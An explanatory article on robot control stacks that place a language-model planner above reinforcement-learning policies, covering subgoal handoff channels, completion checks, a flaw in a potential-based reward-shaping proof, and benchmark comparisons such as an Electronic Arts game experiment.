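# Language-model planners above reinforcement-learning controllers: grounding, hallucinated plans, opacity and safe operation

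## The parts of a planner-and-policy stack

A planner-and-policy stack is a control system for a robot or other autonomous machine that uses two kinds of trained model. A large language model, the planner, turns an instruction and a description of the situation into a series of intermediate targets, or subgoals. A separate network, the low-level policy, turns the current subgoal and the sensor readings into motor commands. The word "stack" covers both models and the channels between them. Companies build such systems for homes and factories, and researchers have tried them in driving, medicine and energy. The design is appealing because it combines the planner's broad knowledge of everyday tasks with the policy's ability to move a particular body. Much of the trouble arises in the connection between the two models. The planner may write a plan that does not fit the room, or name an object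 or ability that does not exist, and an observer may be unable to tell why the machine acted as it did.

### Language models, policies and rewards

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It writes whole passages by adding each predicted token to its input and running again. Further training makes it answer questions and follow instructions. A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. Either can serve as a planner, but both ordinarily output text, which cannot by itself keep a robot arm moving.

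The low-level policy comes from a different tradition, whose standard model is the Markov decision process. A state describes everything about the situation that bears on what happens next. An action is a choice open to the agent. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action alone; that independence from earlier history is what "Markov" refers to. Each step also carries a number, the reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent's task is to maximise the expected value of the return:

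r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on.

A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The value function of a policy gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows that policy from there on. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses an example with three states in a row and two actions. Going forward twice reaches the end and earns a reward of 1 on the last step, while staying gives a reward of −0.1 and leaves the agent at the start. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the policy "always go forward" has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 at the start. The policy "always stay" receives −0.1 at every step forever, so its value there is −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1.

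Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy by trial and error when nobody has written down the transition rule. The agent acts and collects rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions with better results than expected become more likely. On a real robot, the full state is never available, so the policy has to work from observations such as camera images, joint angles and perhaps touch.

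### A mug, four skills and a loop

Hounwanou and colleagues open their paper with an example in which someone asks a robot to bring a mug from the kitchen counter, and to rinse it first if it is dirty. Suppose a service robot given this request has a low-level policy with four skills (reusable behaviours that the planner can call by name): "go to", "pick up", "rinse" and "put down".

Work starts with a state report, the text or images through which the planner receives the situation. The report might be: robot in the living room, gripper empty, mug on the kitchen counter. From this and the request the planner writes a list of subgoals, say "go to the counter", "pick up the mug", "rinse the mug", "go to the sofa", "put down the mug". (The report contains nothing about whether the mug is dirty, so the rinse is a guess. A more careful plan would stop at the counter and wait for a closer look.)

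The low-level policy takes the first subgoal and issues many motor commands each second until a completion check shows that the robot has reached the counter. The next subgoal becomes active only then. The check can be a signal from the environment, a small trained classifier, or a query to the language model. The framework of Hounwanou and colleagues allows all three.

Plans can become outdated, so the loop also needs replanning. In the same framework, the planner receives a new state report after a fixed number of steps and rewrites the rest of the plan. It also receives a new report, with a note of the failure, when a subtask isn't finished within its allotted steps, for example if the mug keeps slipping during "pick up the mug".

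Formally, the low-level policy faces a Markov decision process whose state is a pair (s, g), where s is the situation and g is the active subgoal. The policy picks its action based on both, so in the same kitchen it moves differently when the subgoal is "pick up the mug" than when it is "rinse the mug".

### How low-level policies learn

Many current low-level policies learn partly by imitation, not by reinforcement learning alone. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, and the network learns to reproduce the recorded actions. Zhong (2026), in *Google Gemini Robotics 2发布*, reports that Google DeepMind trained its mid-2026 robot models on a mixture of human remote operation, video examples and simulation.

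Reinforcement learning is the dominant method for walking and whole-body control. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, described its use of the method in *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The company trained a single network to control thousands of simulated robots in parallel over varied terrain and through trips, slips and shoves. Each robot had slightly different physical properties. No simulation matches the real machine exactly, and a policy trained on these variations has a better chance of working on it. The reward favoured movements close to recorded human walking, and also holding the right speed, saving power and withstanding disturbances. Figure then ran the same network on ten real robots without adjustment. This is the company's account of its own product, and it gives no count of falls.

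Even here, imitation and reinforcement learning mix, since the reward encourages the robot to imitate human recordings. With either method, the low-level policy is a trained network with a limited set of skills, which matters more for the stack than how it was trained.

### Four designs that resemble the stack

The phrase "language models and reinforcement learning" covers several other designs, and results about one often do not carry over to another.

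In Text2Reward and Eureka, a language model writes the reward function as program code that scores the robot's behaviour. Engineers train a policy against that score and have the model revise the code in rounds. The language model's work ends before the robot is deployed, so a mug-fetching robot built this way might carry no language model that could misread a request during use. The risk arises during training. Hounwanou and colleagues point out that a faulty reward of this kind can change which behaviour counts as optimal.

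A language model can also be the policy. In GLAM, the model picks each primitive action itself, with no second network beneath it, and reinforcement learning updates its weights as it acts. This works much better in text worlds, where an action is a phrase such as "turn left", than in physical tasks such as grasping a wet mug with a robot hand.

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models themselves, including chatbots unrelated to robots. In this training, the action is the next token, and the reward is a score for the finished answer, based on human preferences or an automatic check for correctness. A planner may well have been trained this way before anyone connected it to a robot. The training shapes how the planner writes plans, but the motor commands still come from a separate controller.

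The design hardest to distinguish from a planner-and-policy stack is the single end-to-end vision-language-action model, in which one network takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands. In its pure form, it has no separate planner and passes no subgoals between models, so there is no intermediate plan for a person to read or a program to check. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a vision-language-action model often serves as the low-level policy in a stack, with a planner above it. Companies also apply the name to systems with internal levels. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* calls its model "a single neural system" but later describes a hierarchy of three levels. A useful test is whether one model passes an identifiable goal to another. If it does, the questions about planners apply.

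### From options to language-model planners

Splitting control into levels is a much older idea than language models. In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave hierarchical reinforcement learning one of its standard formulations, the option. An option has three parts: the set of states in which it may start, the policy to follow while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, the option "pick up the mug" may start when the gripper is empty and the mug is within reach, and it stops when the gripper holds the mug or the attempt has failed. An agent can then choose among options instead of single motor commands, which reduces a task of thousands of steps to a handful of choices.

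Layered control systems used language before they used large language models. Hounwanou and colleagues trace this history through Jacob Andreas, Dan Klein and Sergey Levine, who used short sketches of a task to structure what a policy learned, to Jiang and colleagues, who built a two-level design in which the lower level followed instructions given in language. In these systems, the upper level still had to be trained for its role or get its instructions from people. The planners of 2022 instead used a pretrained language model as the upper level, one that had already learned from a great deal of text about kitchens. SayCan combined the language model's suggestions with learned estimates of what the robot could do at that moment, and Inner Monologue closed the loop by feeding text descriptions of what had happened back into the model.

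An option in reinforcement learning has a policy, a stopping rule and a set of states in which it may start. In a planner-and-policy stack, the skill supplies the policy and the completion check serves as the stopping rule, but the language model has no equivalent of the set of starting states unless engineers supply one. Without it, the planner can call "rinse" while the mug is still on the counter.

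### Three levels in humanoid robots

Humanoid robots have added a third level to this division, because a walking machine must correct its balance far more often than it needs to reconsider what its hands are doing. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three-level design as "a common approach", although its own robot omits the middle level. System 2 is a vision-language model that handles images and instructions. System 1 is a learned vision-language-action model that produces commands, and System 0 is a controller that carries them out as coordinated movement. Roboticists added the name System 0 to two terms from psychology, where System 1 stands for fast, intuitive thought and System 2 for slow deliberation.

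Figure's Helix 02 has all three parts. System 2 interprets the scene and the request, and sequences behaviours such as "carry the bowls to the counter". System 1 takes input from the head and palm cameras, the fingertip sensors and the position of the body, and sets targets for every joint 200 times a second. System 0 turns those targets into actuator commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot upright. When the robot reaches for a mug, System 2 has selected the mug, System 1 guides the hand, and System 0 shifts the robot's weight as the arm extends.

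System 0 has 10 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Figure trained it on more than 1,000 hours of human motion, using reinforcement learning in over 200,000 parallel simulated environments, and says it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. In the company's main demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, completing 61 actions without human help. A single filmed run shows that the robot can do this, but not how often it would succeed.

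Helix 02 divides the work in the same way, but its System 2 passes goals to System 1 as latents, which are lists of numbers inside the network. A person cannot read these as they could read the words "pick up the mug" from the mug robot's planner.

Google DeepMind sells the parts under separate names. Its planner is Gemini Robotics ER 2 (ER stands for embodied reasoning), which Hansen and Xu (2026) announced on 30 July in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. According to The Robot Report, the model observes the room, works out the steps, coordinates with the action model and tracks progress until the task is done. This is a commercial version of the loop described above. Zhong explains that two vision-language-action models sit below the planner, one for whole-body motion and one for grippers and hands. Whole-body control was new. Earlier versions mostly moved an upper body at a table, as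 Constantin (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*. A newer action model followed on 10 November, which Parada (2026) presents in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable.

Figure's latest version, Helix 2.5, dates from 17 September 2026 and is backed by better evidence than a filmed run. The company tested it in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no training data. The robot had to put away scattered toys, fold towels and make beds. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore without a person stepping in for safety. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, reports 237 successes in 420 trials (56%), against 35 in 420 for an otherwise identical system that had not first learned from Figure's recordings of human activity. Helix 2.5 did best at making beds (94 of 140)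 and worst at putting away toys (56 of 140). Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, adds that the new version needed half as much task-specific data as a comparable Helix 02 behaviour.

These results are mostly about carrying out chores, though, rather than planning them. Figure fine-tuned a separate policy for each of the three chores. The shared model beneath them began from random weights, whereas Helix 02 started from a pretrained vision-language model. So the trials did not test whether a planner could take an open-ended request, such as the one about the mug, and choose the right skills in the right order.

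## How the planner hands work to the policy

A planner writes text and a low-level policy takes in numbers, so engineers have to build a channel between them. There are four main kinds. The planner can choose a skill from a fixed menu, write a subgoal in free text, or pass on a learned vector that doesn't correspond to any words. It can also score the robot's progress during training, and the training algorithm adds those scores to the reward. Every channel loses some information between the planner and the policy, however good the planner's reasoning is.

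Menus, sentences and vectors all lead to a policy of the same form:

a ~ π(a | s, g)

The policy π samples an action a given the situation s and the active subgoal g. Depending on the channel between planner and policy, g is an entry in a list, an encoded sentence or a bare vector.

### Menus and sentences

With a menu, g is the name of a skill, such as "pick up" or "rinse". A simple program can check a plan against the menu before the robot moves and reject any name that isn't on it. But the planner can choose only from the skills the engineers thought to include. If the mug stands behind a kettle, the planner may infer from the image that the hand should approach from the left, but the name "pick up" can't convey that direction.

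In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case in simulation at Google DeepMind, using a scripted controller that searched each command for preselected verbs and nouns. The controller carried out the right command almost perfectly and did nothing with a command it could not parse. The full system finished about 95% of a set of hard multi-step tasks. When the team removed parts that supported the planner, such as its written description of the scene or its memory of earlier steps, success fell, in the worst case to nearly zero, even though the controller could still carry out the right command if the planner gave it.

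A planner that writes subgoals as free text is not limited to a menu. In the framework of Hounwanou and colleagues, a small pretrained network turns each subgoal into a list of 384 numbers, which the policy receives together with its encoding of the situation. Vision-language-action models take the sentence directly as tokens. Either way, the policy can respond only to differences in wording that mattered during its training.

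The handoff from planner to policy is fragile. When Hu and colleagues gave one of their smaller policies further training on demonstrations from the same simulator they used for the test, its success rate fell from 41.3% to 7.5% on long tasks and from 63.4% to 54.6% on short ones. They think the policy had probably become worse at following slightly rephrased instructions, which planners produce all the time. To check this, they used a second stack with different models and trained its policy, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, on a single instruction. Its success rate fell from 73.3% to 32.0%.

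The usual training method creates a milder version of this problem. In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026), for example, the low-level policy is trained on correct instructions from a dataset, but in use it receives whatever the planner generates.

Subtask sentences can also omit details the policy needs. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that is supposed to put a hammer on a towel but keeps going for a mushroom. The planner, a current vision-language model, diagnoses the error correctly. But the policy accepts only subtask sentences, so the planner can only resend "reach for the hammer", and the robot repeats the mistake. A useful correction would have been "move right and up", but an ordinary policy of this kind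 has never learned to follow such a command.

To fix this, they trained the policy on many styles of command, including small motions, pixel coordinates and paths for the gripper. They used other models to expand 38,000 task labels into nearly 2 million commands. When a person replaced the planner and could use every style, the success rate came close to 100%. When the team restricted that person to one style at a time, the best style depended on the task. Coordinates worked best for objects that the policy could not identify by name, and small motions worked best for tasks about spatial relations. The policy was the same throughout, so these differences came from the style of command.

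Engineers have also tried using program code and images of the desired result. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes code as precise but brittle, and says images are rich but take a lot of computation to generate. Natural language is ambiguous, but it remains the most common format because it suits the models that serve as planners.

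### Vectors without words

With a latent channel, the planner passes the policy a vector instead of a sentence. In *RationalVLA* (2025), the language model outputs a special action token, and the network's internal vector for that token becomes the policy's goal. A second special token lets the model reject an instruction that makes no sense in the current scene. In an earlier design, the model wrote a chat-like reply before the action token. *OpenHelix* (2025) places the token directly after the instruction, so there is no reply to read.

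A vector lets the training signal flow back from the policy into the planner, so engineers can train the two together, and the vector can come to carry details that nobody would put into a sentence. It also suits two models that run at different speeds, because the policy can keep acting on the latest vector while the slower planner computes the next one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that one such system, HiRT, doubled the control frequency with about the same success on static tasks. On tasks with moving objects, success rose from 48% to 75%.

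The speed difference also creates a risk, since the policy may act on a vector that the planner computed before the mug moved. The survey recommends tracking the age of each subgoal to identify stale guidance. This works with any channel, but other checks, such as having a program look up the word "mug" in a list of objects in the room, do not work with a vector.

### Deciding that a subgoal is finished

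The channel also needs a rule for when one subgoal ends and the next begins. Hounwanou and colleagues check completion with a function Done(s, g), which equals 1 if the situation s satisfies the subgoal g and 0 otherwise. The plan is a list g₁, g₂, …, g_K, and a pointer marks the active subgoal. After every action, the loop evaluates Done for that subgoal. If the result is 1, the pointer moves to the next subgoal and a counter resets. If it is 0, the counter increases by one. The failure trigger for replanning fires when the counter reaches a budget B, and the periodic trigger fires every H steps.

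The failure trigger responds to a subgoal that never finishes, but not to a check that wrongly reports success, because the pointer has then already moved on and the counter has reset to zero. The periodic trigger is the one that gives the planner another chance to detect that the mug is still on the countertop.

Hu and colleagues compared three rules for handing control back to the planner. On long tasks, a success detector did best, scoring 57.4%, and a fixed eight-second timer scored 52.4%. Letting the planner predict how long each command would take did worst, at 43.5%, probably because the policy's speed varied too much to predict. However, the detector was a vision-language model with access to the simulator's record of which objects were touching, which no real robot has.

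The team then added errors to the detector's answers. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, up to 50%, false reports of success cut performance drastically because the planner moved on to the next command before the last one was done. Missed successes did less damage, partly because the team made each error independent of the one before, so a detector that missed a success would probably catch it a moment later. A real detector that cannot see the mug in the gripper may keep missing the success for a long time.

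Some published systems don't specify a rule for deciding when a subtask has ended. *Hybrid Framework for Robotic Manipulation* (Saad, Hussain and Suhaib, 2026) describes a system that passes commands such as "Move to the cube" to policies trained by reinforcement learning and replans when the environment changes. Its pseudocode contains no such rule.

Hounwanou and colleagues found a simpler problem, with wording. They first tested their planner alone, on 20 tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and goals. The planner was a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, a model from 2024 that is weak by current standards. Every output parsed as a list of subgoals, but on average the plans covered only 54.8% of the correct subgoals and included 5.3 extraneous ones. The model's plans had eight entries, compared with about 3.6 in a correct plan, and many of the eight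 described single turns and steps. A correct subgoal counted as covered if at least half of its content words appeared in one of the model's subgoals, so the score depended on wording as well as meaning.

They then joined the planner to a policy in DoorKey, a MiniGrid task in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The completion check looked for phrases such as "unlock the door", but the planner wrote steps like "Turn left to face east again", which never matched. As a result, the plan pointer never advanced in three training runs, and the policy spent each episode with the first entry of the plan as its subgoal. The team had switched off the failure trigger, which is meant for this case. Periodic replanning happened only every 1,000 steps, while an episode lasted about 348 steps.

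The combined system succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, against 28.1% for the same learning algorithm without a planner. This difference is weak evidence against planners, because the confidence intervals overlap and the runs lasted 30,000 steps in a task that usually needs about 500,000. The zero is more informative than the percentages, because all the software ran without an error and the subgoals still had no useful effect. A language model could check completion by judging the meaning of a phrase instead of matching keywords, but it would add a model call to every action.

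### Turning the planner's scores into reward

The fourth channel works through training. A policy that earns a reward only when it delivers the mug may practise for a long time before its first success. Reward shaping, which gives extra reward for progress along the way, can shorten that time, and a language model can estimate the progress.

Careless reward shaping can teach a policy the wrong behaviour. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a learner that must ride a bicycle to a goal and receives extra reward for balancing. It may learn to ride in circles, because the balancing rewards add up and turning towards the goal risks a fall.

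Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave the standard solution in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Assign each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. Then pay the learner for changes in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and γ the discount factor. A learner that rides in a circle now gains nothing overall, because it pays back on the way down what it earned on the way up. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this extra reward never changes which policy is best. They also proved that any other form of added reward can change it, unless one assumes more about the task.

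Hounwanou and colleagues carry the idea over to planners. They call the decision process with states (s, g) a Goal-Augmented Markov decision process. After an action, the situation changes by the ordinary transition rule, and the subgoal changes by a rule that depends on the completion check. The language model scores between 0 and 1 how close the agent is to finishing the subgoal, and the potential Φ(s, g) is that score times a constant c. To the ordinary reward they add

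F(s, g, s′) = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

Their proof relies on a sum that telescopes. Suppose that the subgoal stays the same, and write Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on for the potentials at successive steps. The extra reward over a whole run, with the usual discounting, is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀

The term γΦ₁ in the first bracket cancels −γΦ₁ from the second, and later terms cancel the same way. The term left at the end of the sum shrinks to zero because the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. Since Φ₀ is fixed before the first action, every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Hounwanou and colleagues conclude that the language model's scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the best policy, and that bad scores can only slow learning. They confirmed this on their three-state chain with four sets of potentials, one with values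 10 to 20 times the size of the reward.

Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the potential of the final state must be zero in tasks that end, because no later step cancels it. His counterexample has two exits, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. For any γ above about 0.1, the shaped reward is higher at the exit with a reward of 0. The check on the three-state chain does not meet Grześ's condition, because it gives every state a potential of 1, including the final one. The best policy there has a value of 0.9 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71, where 0.81 is the discounted potential of the final state, left uncancelled. This did no harm only because the chain has a single exit.

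Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, meet the condition. They show a small vision-language model pairs of images, ask which is closer to the goal, and fit a score to the answers. The score becomes a potential between 0 and 0.9, set to zero at the end of an episode. Reaching the goal earns 1, so the reward for the last step is still positive after the potential is subtracted. In simulated manipulation tasks the policies learned faster, although the model often judged the images wrongly. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a comparison on a humanoid robot, found only marginal improvements in learning speed, but the potential-based terms tolerated changes of scale much better than ordinary shaping did.

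Rewards that a language model writes as free-form code lack this protection. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which course of action scores highest.

### What happens when the subgoal changes

A planner-and-policy stack changes its subgoal all the time, and here the argument of Hounwanou and colleagues breaks down. Their term contains the old subgoal g in both places. Suppose the agent arrives in s′, the check fires, and the subgoal becomes g′. The step just taken paid γΦ(s′, g). The next step subtracts Φ(s′, g′), which is a different number, so the two no longer cancel. If the change follows the action at step t, the sum keeps a residue of

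γ^(t+1) [Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s′, g′)]

An agent that has just finished a subgoal scores high on that subgoal and usually low on the next one. The leftover reward is therefore a bonus for finishing subgoals, including mistaken ones.

The bonus can reverse the ranking. For example, a robot in the kitchen holds a clean mug and is two steps from the sofa, where delivering the mug earns a reward of 1. The planner has wrongly put "rinse the mug" first, and the sink is one step away in the wrong direction. The potential for "rinse the mug" is 1 at the sink and 0 elsewhere, and the potential for "go to the sofa" is 0 everywhere. The value of γ is 0.9. All final potentials are zero, so Grześ's condition holds.

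If the robot goes straight to the sofa, it receives the delivery reward on the second step, worth 0.9 after discounting, and no extra reward on the way. If it visits the sink first, it delivers on the fourth step, which is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, but the step to the sink also adds 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If the subgoal stayed the same, the step away from the sink would subtract 1, or 0.9 after discounting, and bring the total back to 0.729. Changing the subgoal removes that penalty, because the potential at the sink is now 0. The detour therefore earns 1.629 in total, more than the direct route. It would still earn more with any potential scale c above 0.19.

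The repair is to use the new subgoal in the first term:

F = γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g)

The step to the sink then gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, the detour is worth 0.729, and the direct route is better. This is the 1999 formula applied to the pairs (s, g). Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, had already proved the more general result for potentials that change over time. The ranking of policies stays the same as long as each state's potential is taken at the time the agent visits it, so that the amount added on arrival equals the amount subtracted on departure.

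Hounwanou and colleagues do not address the problem later in their paper. They state in their proof that the rule for changing subgoals does not affect the argument, and their algorithm uses the faulty term. Their discussion covers unbounded scores, a check that never fires and the overhead of replanning. Their experiments could not have revealed the error, because the three-state check involves no change of subgoal and the DoorKey runs had shaping switched off to save computing time.

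Replanning makes this worse because it also changes the subgoal. If a periodic replan puts "rinse the mug" back on the list, the robot can collect the bonus again for a second trip to the sink.

Some designers want the policy to earn a bonus for finishing subgoals. *Divide and Conquer* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes GLIDER, a system for text-based tasks in which the lower-level model receives a reward of 1 when it completes the planner's subtask and 0 otherwise. This teaches the model to do what the planner asks, whether or not it is sensible. With corrected shaping, by contrast, the best policy maximizes only the task's own reward, so it skips the rinse if the rinse is useless. Designers have to choose between the two, because a policy that follows every subgoal will also follow bad ones.

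### Why the guarantee does not make training safe

Even the corrected result concerns the best policy, which training may not produce. Devlin and Kudenko restate the conditions under which Q-learning, a basic reinforcement-learning method, reaches that policy. One is that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. For a real robot arm, those actions would include dropping the mug and swinging at people nearby. This convergence theorem also covers a learner that keeps its estimates in a table, whereas robot policies are neural networks.

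Wrong scores do harm during training. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose initial value estimates include the potentials. A planner that wrongly scores the area around a hot stove as promising therefore acts like a false initial estimate in the learner. Enough experience will correct the estimate, but until then the robot spends more time near the stove. If training stops early, the false estimate may survive in the finished policy. Hounwanou and colleagues themselves note that a bad potential can slow learning without limit and steer exploration away from useful states.

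An optimal policy can also be unsafe if the reward doesn't penalize harm. If delivery earns a reward of 1 and there is no penalty for spilling hot water on someone, a policy that spills on the way to the sofa can be optimal. Potential-based shaping doesn't fix this, because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

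## The case for dividing the work between two kinds of model

The usual argument for the stack has three premises:

1. Reinforcement learning alone explores poorly on long tasks with rare rewards.
2. Language models already know how tasks break down into steps.
3. Language models are too slow for fast control and know too little about dynamics, meaning how bodies and objects move under force.

If all three premises hold, the language model should plan and a trained policy should act. The third has weakened most. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that appeared in September 2026, can steer a robot arm without robot-specific training.

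Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) make almost this argument in *Hybrid LLM-Augmented RL Agents for Complex Sequential Decision Tasks*. In their results table, the combined agent beats every rival in every column, but the figures are not measurements. The paper introduces them as "realistic values inspired by benchmarks". The discussion says that removing subgoals does the most damage, but the table shows a larger drop from removing the language model's feedback. One sentence calls a test environment "aligned with your sustainability interests", which reads like a chatbot's reply to its user. The same three researchers did run a real experiment, the DoorKey test, for their reward-shaping paper, but the planner had no useful effect.

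### Long tasks and rare rewards

Suppose a robot has four possible moves at each step, and only one sequence of ten moves earns a reward. A learner that acts at random finds that sequence about once in 4¹⁰ attempts, or roughly a million. With an extra reward at the halfway point, each half takes about 4⁵ = 1,024 attempts, so a learner that masters the first half before starting on the second needs about 2,000 in total.

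*L2M2* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, 2025) reports a case almost as stark. Four simulated tanks had to cross a StarCraft II map with cliffs, ramps and dead ends. QMIX, a standard multi-agent training algorithm, had a win rate of 0% after 20 million training steps. In a version of the task with preset waypoints on the same terrain, where a simple rule picked one of three marked paths at random, QMIX won 83% of games. So the first premise holds here, but waypoints were enough to solve the problem without a language model.

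Splitting a task can help even when one language model does both jobs. In GLIDER, a text-based system by Hu and colleagues, the planner and the controller are the same Llama-3-8B model, and only a short prompt marks which role it has. GLIDER scored 68.3 out of 100 on unseen science tasks, while the same model with the same training stages but a single level scored 53.9. With Llama models of one and three billion parameters, the gain was only four or five points. These results support using two levels, but they don't show that the levels should be different kinds of model.

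Geng and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1-8B as a planner above agents that learned with QMIX. In an arena without obstacles, these agents won 94.8% of games after 200,000 training steps, while QMIX alone needed a million steps to reach 95.6%. The often-repeated claim that a planner saves 80% of the training samples comes from this comparison. The saving means little in an arena divided by a wall with a passage, where both systems nearly always failed. The planner's agents won 8.75% of games there after 200,000 steps, and QMIX alone won 6.25% after 1.5 million.

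It is also unclear how much of the saving in training steps came from the language model's knowledge. The state report listed each available move and the predicted distance to the target after it. In an empty arena, a one-line program that always picks the move with the shortest distance would plan just as well, but Geng and colleagues did not test one. The count of training steps also leaves out the computation needed to run Llama, which was one reason they kept the training short.

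The StarCraft map without waypoints is better evidence, because a rule that always heads for the target can get stuck in dead ends. Llama guided the tanks through the open centre of the map, and they won 68% of games, compared with 15% under an earlier learned planner. But the results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The tanks also used policies trained on the version with waypoints, so the planner depended on training that somebody had already broken into steps.

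### The Electronic Arts experiment

In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026) compared a planner-and-policy stack with two alternatives in a small shooting game they built for the test. Most of the researchers work at the games company Electronic Arts. In the game, two teams of two fight over a zone that appears at a random place in an arena. A team wins by holding the zone for eight seconds in total, and loses half its progress whenever one of its players dies. If nobody has won after 60 seconds, the game is a draw.

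In the hybrid team, the planner is Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google that is weak by current standards. About twice a second, it picks one of four skills for each player: go to the zone, fight, defend the zone from inside, or retreat to a health pickup. The state report gives health and distances mostly as labels such as "HIGH" or "NEAR". Each skill is a separate policy trained by reinforcement learning for 10 million steps with its own reward. It acts 12.5 times a second on what its player can observe.

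One rival is a flat policy, a single network that learned the whole game in 30 million steps. It trained first against copies of itself and then against a simple scripted team. The other is a behaviour tree, a standard tool in game programming. It checks hand-written conditions in order of priority: retreat if health is low, defend if in or near the zone, fight if an enemy is visible, and otherwise go to the zone. A shared record stops both players from defending the zone at once. Each pairing played 1,000 games.

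| Pairing | First team won | Second team won | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid against flat policy | 67.0% | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Behaviour tree against flat policy | 72.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% |
| Behaviour tree against hybrid | 51.5% | 46.4% | 2.1% |

The behaviour tree, which has no language model, beat the flat policy by a wider margin than the hybrid did, so the hybrid's win may not be due to its language-model planner. The tree and the hybrid both divide the game into four tactics, which is the most likely reason both did well. The experiment can't confirm this, because the hybrid had other advantages over the flat policy. Its skills were trained for a combined 40 million steps, it had four networks instead of one, and its planner received information about the whole arena.

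The flat policy was the best at fighting, with about two kills per death, compared with 0.9 for the hybrid and 0.4 for the tree. It lost because it spent too little time in the zone. Its reward may partly explain this, since it earned 3 for each kill, with more for damage, and 10 for winning. The delay before a win also matters. All the policies trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so if the flat policy acted as often as the skills did, a win 20 seconds away counted for only about 8% of its full value. The first premise describes this kind of difficulty, though a different reward might have reduced it.

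Hösch and colleagues call the hybrid "statistically equivalent" to the behaviour tree because the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.103). But a non-significant result does not establish equivalence, because the data may also be compatible with a large difference. The published counts give a 95% confidence interval for the tree's lead of about −1 to +11 percentage points, and an 11-point lead would matter to most game designers. To show equivalence, the researchers would have had to choose in advance the largest gap they considered negligible, then show that the whole interval lay within it.

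They offer three possible reasons why the hybrid did no better than the tree. The planner was told which skill was active but not how well it was going. It sometimes switched skills too early. A switch could also leave a policy in a situation that its training had not covered, because each skill was trained in its own simplified scene. All three problems concern the connection between the levels, so a planner with better tactics would not necessarily fix them. The speed of the game was probably another handicap, because the model had to answer twice a second and was therefore told to reply with two numbers and no reasoning.

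Much of the tree's content reappears in the language model's prompt, although the model was also supposed to remove the need for hand-written rules. The prompt limits "retreat" to players with critical health who are outside the zone when a pickup is available, and it calls for one player to defend the perimeter while the other holds the zone. Testing Gemma without this advice would show how much it could work out on its own. Another useful comparison would put hand-written rules in charge of the same trained skills. Hösch and colleagues say the tree used the same four skills, but they also describe its controls as rule-based. The tree's players hit with 96% of their shots and the hybrid's with 32%, so the tree probably used its own hand-written versions of the skills.

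Each system played 90 games against human teams. The hybrid won 25.6% of them, the tree 13.3% and the flat policy 1.1%. Nine of the 15 participants chose the hybrid as the most human-like opponent, often because it seemed to adapt or vary its tactics. People may find a fixed set of priorities easier to predict than a language model's choices. With so few participants, each playing many games, the difference in win rates is only suggestive.

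### What language models know about tasks

The Electronic Arts experiment hardly tests the second premise, since the engineers had already divided the game into skills. RoboMME, a benchmark of 16 simulated tabletop tasks that require memory, tests it more directly. In some tasks, the robot has to find a cube under one of several containers after the containers have swapped places. In one mode, the model only chooses a skill from a list and points to an object in the image. A program with full access to the simulator then carries out the skill, so the score mostly reflects planning and perception.

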